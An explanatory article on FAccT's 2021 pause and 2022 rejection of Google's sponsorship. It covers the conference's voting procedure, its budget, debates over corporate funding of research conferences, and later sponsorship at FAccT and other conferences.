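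The conference had close ties to Gebru and Mitchell. Gebru, one of its founders, had served on its first Executive Committee, Mitchell was one of that year's program chairs, and the Stochastic Parrots paper was about to appear there. Ekstrand told CNN, in the article on KTVZ, that Gebru took no part in the decision, though critics could still have suspected the organisers of siding with their friends. FAccT also had a stronger reason to object than most conferences, because it covers the harms of AI and needs companies to let their researchers publish on them.

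Ekstrand told Inside Higher Ed that Google's staff could still attend and present their work despite the pause. He would not say whether FAccT had refunded Google, so it is unclear whether the conference gave up any money that year. He told Times Higher Education that Google would be "on equal footing" with other organisations when FAccT chose its next sponsors.

DeepMind, Google's sister company at Alphabet, remained a sponsor, so Alphabet lost one of its two places on the list. Facebook's AI division, Twitter, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and several foundations also remained sponsors, according to *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022).

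Other conferences had dropped sponsors before. A European privacy conference stopped taking money from Palantir, a data analysis company, in 2016 after participants pulled out, according to Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*. In 2018, academics withdrew from the Amsterdam Privacy Conference because Palantir was sponsoring it. Protesters had objected to Palantir's database of immigrants for the US government, whereas FAccT acted after a dispute over how Google treated its own researchers.

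### The 2022 vote

The Executive Committee had acted alone in 2021. For 2022 it gave the much larger Steering Committee a say over each sponsor. FAccT's *Sponsorship Benefits*, the page for prospective sponsors, set out the procedure:

1. The sponsorship chairs emailed the Steering Committee the name of a proposed sponsor.
2. Members had at least a week to object. They had to cite evidence about that particular sponsor and argue that its support would impede the conference's mission.
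3. If the sponsor was returning, two objections triggered a vote. New sponsors always went to a vote.
4. Members received a ballot with a link to the objections, and voted to accept or decline.
5. The sponsorship chairs sent the sponsor a summary of the discussion.

The rules favored acceptance. To reject a sponsor, more than half of the Steering Committee had to vote, and most of the non-blank votes had to be for "decline". If too few people voted, the sponsor was accepted unless a majority of the Executive Committee declined it in a separate ballot. The Steering Committee had 72 members in 2023, so 37 had to vote, and 19 of those could reject a sponsor.

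According to Barocas and Hildebrandt's *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023), the committee rejected Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company. Google probably counted as a returning sponsor, in which case at least two members must have objected to it. It is unclear what the objections were. Some members may still have been protesting the departures of Gebru and Mitchell, and others may have had different complaints about the company.

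Alphabet was still one of the conference's joint largest funders in the year that the committee rejected Google, because FAccT accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, another Alphabet company. Amazon, Sony AI and Luminate, a foundation, gave the same amount, and no sponsor gave more.

Some of the people entitled to vote had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences. Barocas and Hildebrandt counted 18 such people among the 72 members, including seven affiliated with Microsoft, which competes with Google, and three with Google itself. The published procedure did not stop any of them from voting on Google, though the membership may have been somewhat different in 2022.

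### What sponsors pay for

FAccT raised $365,000 from sponsors in 2022, 71% of it from companies. The conference spent $786,500, so sponsors covered nearly half of its costs and companies about a third. Registration fees brought in only $187,000. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society that runs the conference, made a one-time gift of another $223,000.

Barocas and Hildebrandt separated the costs of holding the conference at all from those that were merely desirable:

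| Expense in 2022 | Amount | Essential? |
|---|---:|---|
| Travel support and accessibility grants | $190,000 | No |
| Catering | $130,000 | No |
| Fee to ACM | $110,000 | Yes |
| Venue | $96,500 | Yes |
| Diversity scholars and community keynote | $80,000 | No |
| Event management | $55,000 | Yes |
| Invited speakers | $50,000 | No |
| Streaming | $40,000 | Yes |
| Online platform and transcription | $35,000 | Yes |

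They put the essential costs at $386,500, about $200,000 more than the registration fees. But the five items they called essential add up to only $336,500. The $50,000 difference is exactly the cost of invited speakers, which they listed as inessential, so the shortfall was probably closer to $150,000.

FAccT could afford to refuse Google alone. Even at the top rate of $75,000, Google's sponsorship would not quite have covered the diversity scholars and the community keynote. Refusing every company would have cost $260,000. Without the ACM's gift, the conference would then have had $292,000 from registration and foundations, too little for even the essential items. It would have had to raise its fees or find other funders, and would have had nothing left for travel grants, which help students, campaigners and researchers from poorer countries, some of whom have experienced the harms of AI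 first-hand.

Other conferences rely less on sponsors, according to the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. He commented on *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a March 2022 article by Klaudia Jaźwińska published by Princeton CITP. He wrote that every conference he had been involved with paid its core costs out of registration fees and spent companies' money on things it could cut, such as student travel grants.

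### Arguments about corporate sponsorship

Young and her co-authors presented their critique at FAccT itself in June 2022. They argued that technology companies took part to certify their commitment to ethics, and that the conference's dependence on them left too little room for people harmed by AI. Companies had also paid for social events around the conference, including a Facebook reception in Barcelona in 2020, held in a restaurant that resembled "a wine cave".

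At the same meeting, Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop to hold a fair of activist magazines. Young and colleagues called the fair FAccT's most successful attempt to include activists, but thought it had also made Google look more radical. The hosts were presumably Gebru and Mitchell's team. If so, a strict ban on Google-funded events would have stopped the kind of work the boycotters later defended.

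The critique's main example was a paper from FAccT's 2021 meeting, an audit of hiring software made by Pymetrics. The company had funded the university researchers and limited what they could examine, and four of the eight authors were its employees. The group disclosed all this in the published paper and found that the software met an American legal standard for avoiding discrimination. Pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited".

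This was a serious conflict of interest, but it had little to do with conference sponsorship. Pymetrics paid the researchers but did not sponsor FAccT that year, so a stricter sponsorship policy would not have kept the paper out. Young and colleagues' main proposals also went beyond sponsorship. They wanted the ACM to build a field-wide register of research funding, and they wanted FAccT to invite many more activists and hold open debates.

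Other industries provide better evidence that funding can influence research. Young and colleagues cited reviews of medical studies, which found that trials funded by drug companies were more likely to favor the companies' products. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry and urged universities to discuss what conditions to place on the technology companies' money. Neither comparison shows that sponsors affect which papers a conference accepts. FAccT's reviewers do not see authors' names, and its sponsors have no say over the program.

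Dietterich complained that Jaźwińska's article contained many fears but no evidence that companies controlled the research agenda. He suggested that academia might instead be influencing companies, because they had hired so many professors. He made an exception for research on power and on the social effects of AI, where he thought academics had to act as a counterweight to industry. Much of the research published at FAccT, the one conference that had dropped Google, is of this kind, so his reassurance is weakest there.

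The Executive Committee had meanwhile asked for a review of the policy, including the option of taking money only from foundations. Barocas, who worked at Microsoft Research and acknowledged this as a conflict of interest, wrote the review with Hildebrandt, a legal scholar in Brussels and Nijmegen, and they finished it in July 2023. They accepted that sponsors might distort which questions researchers asked or how they presented their results. A sponsor might also gain undeserved legitimacy, put people off attending, or get an advantage in recruiting. A conference that depended on a sponsor would also find it hard to refuse the sponsor's demands.

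They still saw reasons to take money from companies with a conflict of interest. One was that sponsorship served as a "tax" on the businesses that did most to cause the problems FAccT studied and that stood to benefit from its research. They would have preferred a real tax, distributed by independent public bodies, but thought this politically unlikely in many countries.

The comparison with a tax is weak because a company can stop sponsoring whenever it likes and, unlike a taxpayer, gets publicity for its money. In 2022, a $75,000 sponsorship included thanks from the stage at the opening and closing sessions, a large logo on the website, up to eight free registrations, and the contact details of attendees who agreed to share them.

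Their argument about foundations is stronger. Many foundations owe their wealth to technology fortunes or invest in companies a conference might want to avoid. Foundations also support civil society groups that deal directly with the harms of AI and have fewer other sources of money. If FAccT took only foundation money, it might distance itself from technology companies but leave less funding for those groups.

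Barocas and Hildebrandt were also uneasy about the 2022 vote because they feared the committee would end up rejecting only companies that had recently been in the news, even if other sponsors had much in common with them. This is a fair objection to a vote meant to judge companies' overall conduct. It is weaker against a protest over a particular act, which can only target the company responsible. That defence works for the rejection of Google but not of Meta, which had no part in Gebru and Mitchell's departures.

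They did not think written criteria would help. They knew of no conference that had developed rigorous ones and expected arguments over the wording. A company that met the criteria could also claim that FAccT approved of it. They preferred to let the conference's chairs judge each sponsor, keep the rule that two objections trigger a vote, and state publicly that accepting money did not imply endorsement.

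Other recommendations addressed conflicts of interest and dependence on sponsors. Members with ties to a proposed sponsor or its direct competitors would not vote on that sponsor. No sponsor would provide more than 20% of the sponsorship money, registration fees would cover the essential costs, and FAccT would publish how much each sponsor gave. As of August 2023, the Steering Committee had not approved the recommendations.

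### FAccT's sponsors since 2022

FAccT had already made some changes for its 2023 meeting. Its *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* included the disclaimer about endorsement and an instruction to sponsors not to organise parties around the conference. FAccT also dropped the automatic vote on new sponsors, so every proposal now needed two objections to reach a ballot. The committee now vetted sponsors before the chairs first contacted them, so it could turn a company down before the company had offered anything, which would make a public rejection like Google's less likely.

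FAccT's current *Sponsorship Policy* keeps this procedure and the disclaimer. Its rule on events is looser, as FAccT states only that it does not support those aimed at recruitment, brand promotion or similar goals. The chairs share the final budget on the conference's Slack channel. The policy has no rule against people voting on their own employer, and the top sponsorship price is still $75,000. The disclaimer probably does little to reduce what a sponsor gains, since everyone in the hall hears the company thanked and few are likely to read the policy.

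Both companies that the committee rejected in 2022 have since returned in some form. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) listed Google DeepMind and Meta among the supporters of that year's meeting, along with Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok. Venkatasubramanian, who had announced the pause in 2021, and Kristian Lum of Google DeepMind were both keynote speakers.

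Meta had clearly returned. Google's case is less simple, because in April 2023 it merged Google Brain, Gebru's former laboratory, with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. FAccT had never dropped DeepMind, so the 2025 listing partly continues an old sponsorship. But the sponsor now also included the laboratory at the centre of the dispute, so the committee could no longer reject Google while taking DeepMind's money, as it had in 2022.

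It is unclear whether the Steering Committee voted on either company. Under the current rules, it would have voted on either one only if two members had objected. The list also included Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his wife Wendy. This supports Barocas and Hildebrandt's point that foundation money can come from the same industry.

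FAccT met in Montréal in 2026, but it is unclear who sponsored the meeting. Authors submitted a record 985 full papers, up from 812, according to FAccT (2026). The return of large technology companies does not seem to have driven many researchers away, although a few may have stayed away on principle without noticeably affecting the total.

### Larger conferences

Gebru told CNN in 2021 that she hoped more conferences would reconsider their relationships with technology companies. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had stayed open to Google, and Google DeepMind was a Diamond Sponsor by 2024, according to its *ICML 2024*. NeurIPS planned to revise its sponsorship policy in 2021, but because of concerns about Huawei rather than Google. VentureBeat reported that people had raised questions about Huawei, a NeurIPS sponsor that had reportedly built a system for Chinese authorities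 to detect Uighur Muslims.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which holds a leading conference on language technology, adapted its policy on sponsors' conflicts of interest directly from FAccT's but still took Google's money. ACL's *Sponsors* lists Google among ten companies in the top tier for 2025. A procedure like FAccT's allows a conference to reject a sponsor, but only if its members want to.

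The need for money only partly explains why these conferences kept Google as a sponsor. ACL had about 30 sponsors in 2025 and could probably have replaced one more easily than FAccT could. The large conferences also relied on Google's staff as organisers and authors, and students attended partly to find jobs. Their organisers had less reason to see Google's conduct as their concern, because the conferences were not mainly about holding companies to account.

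Companies commonly sponsored computer science conferences long before the dispute. In *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, Wang (2026) counted the corporate sponsors of 172 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. The share of conferences with a corporate sponsor rose from under half to over 70% in the late 2000s, and machine learning was among the fields where sponsorship later grew fastest. Fewer than a fifth of the companies accounted for 80% of the sponsorships.

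Wang also found a moderate decline after 2020. The boycott might have contributed, but Wang suggested that the pandemic was partly responsible, since online meetings offer sponsors less publicity and fewer chances to meet people. Google was also missing from an early list of sponsors for ACL's 2026 meeting, but so were Amazon and IBM, which had both sponsored the previous meeting, and part of the list was still marked "coming soon".
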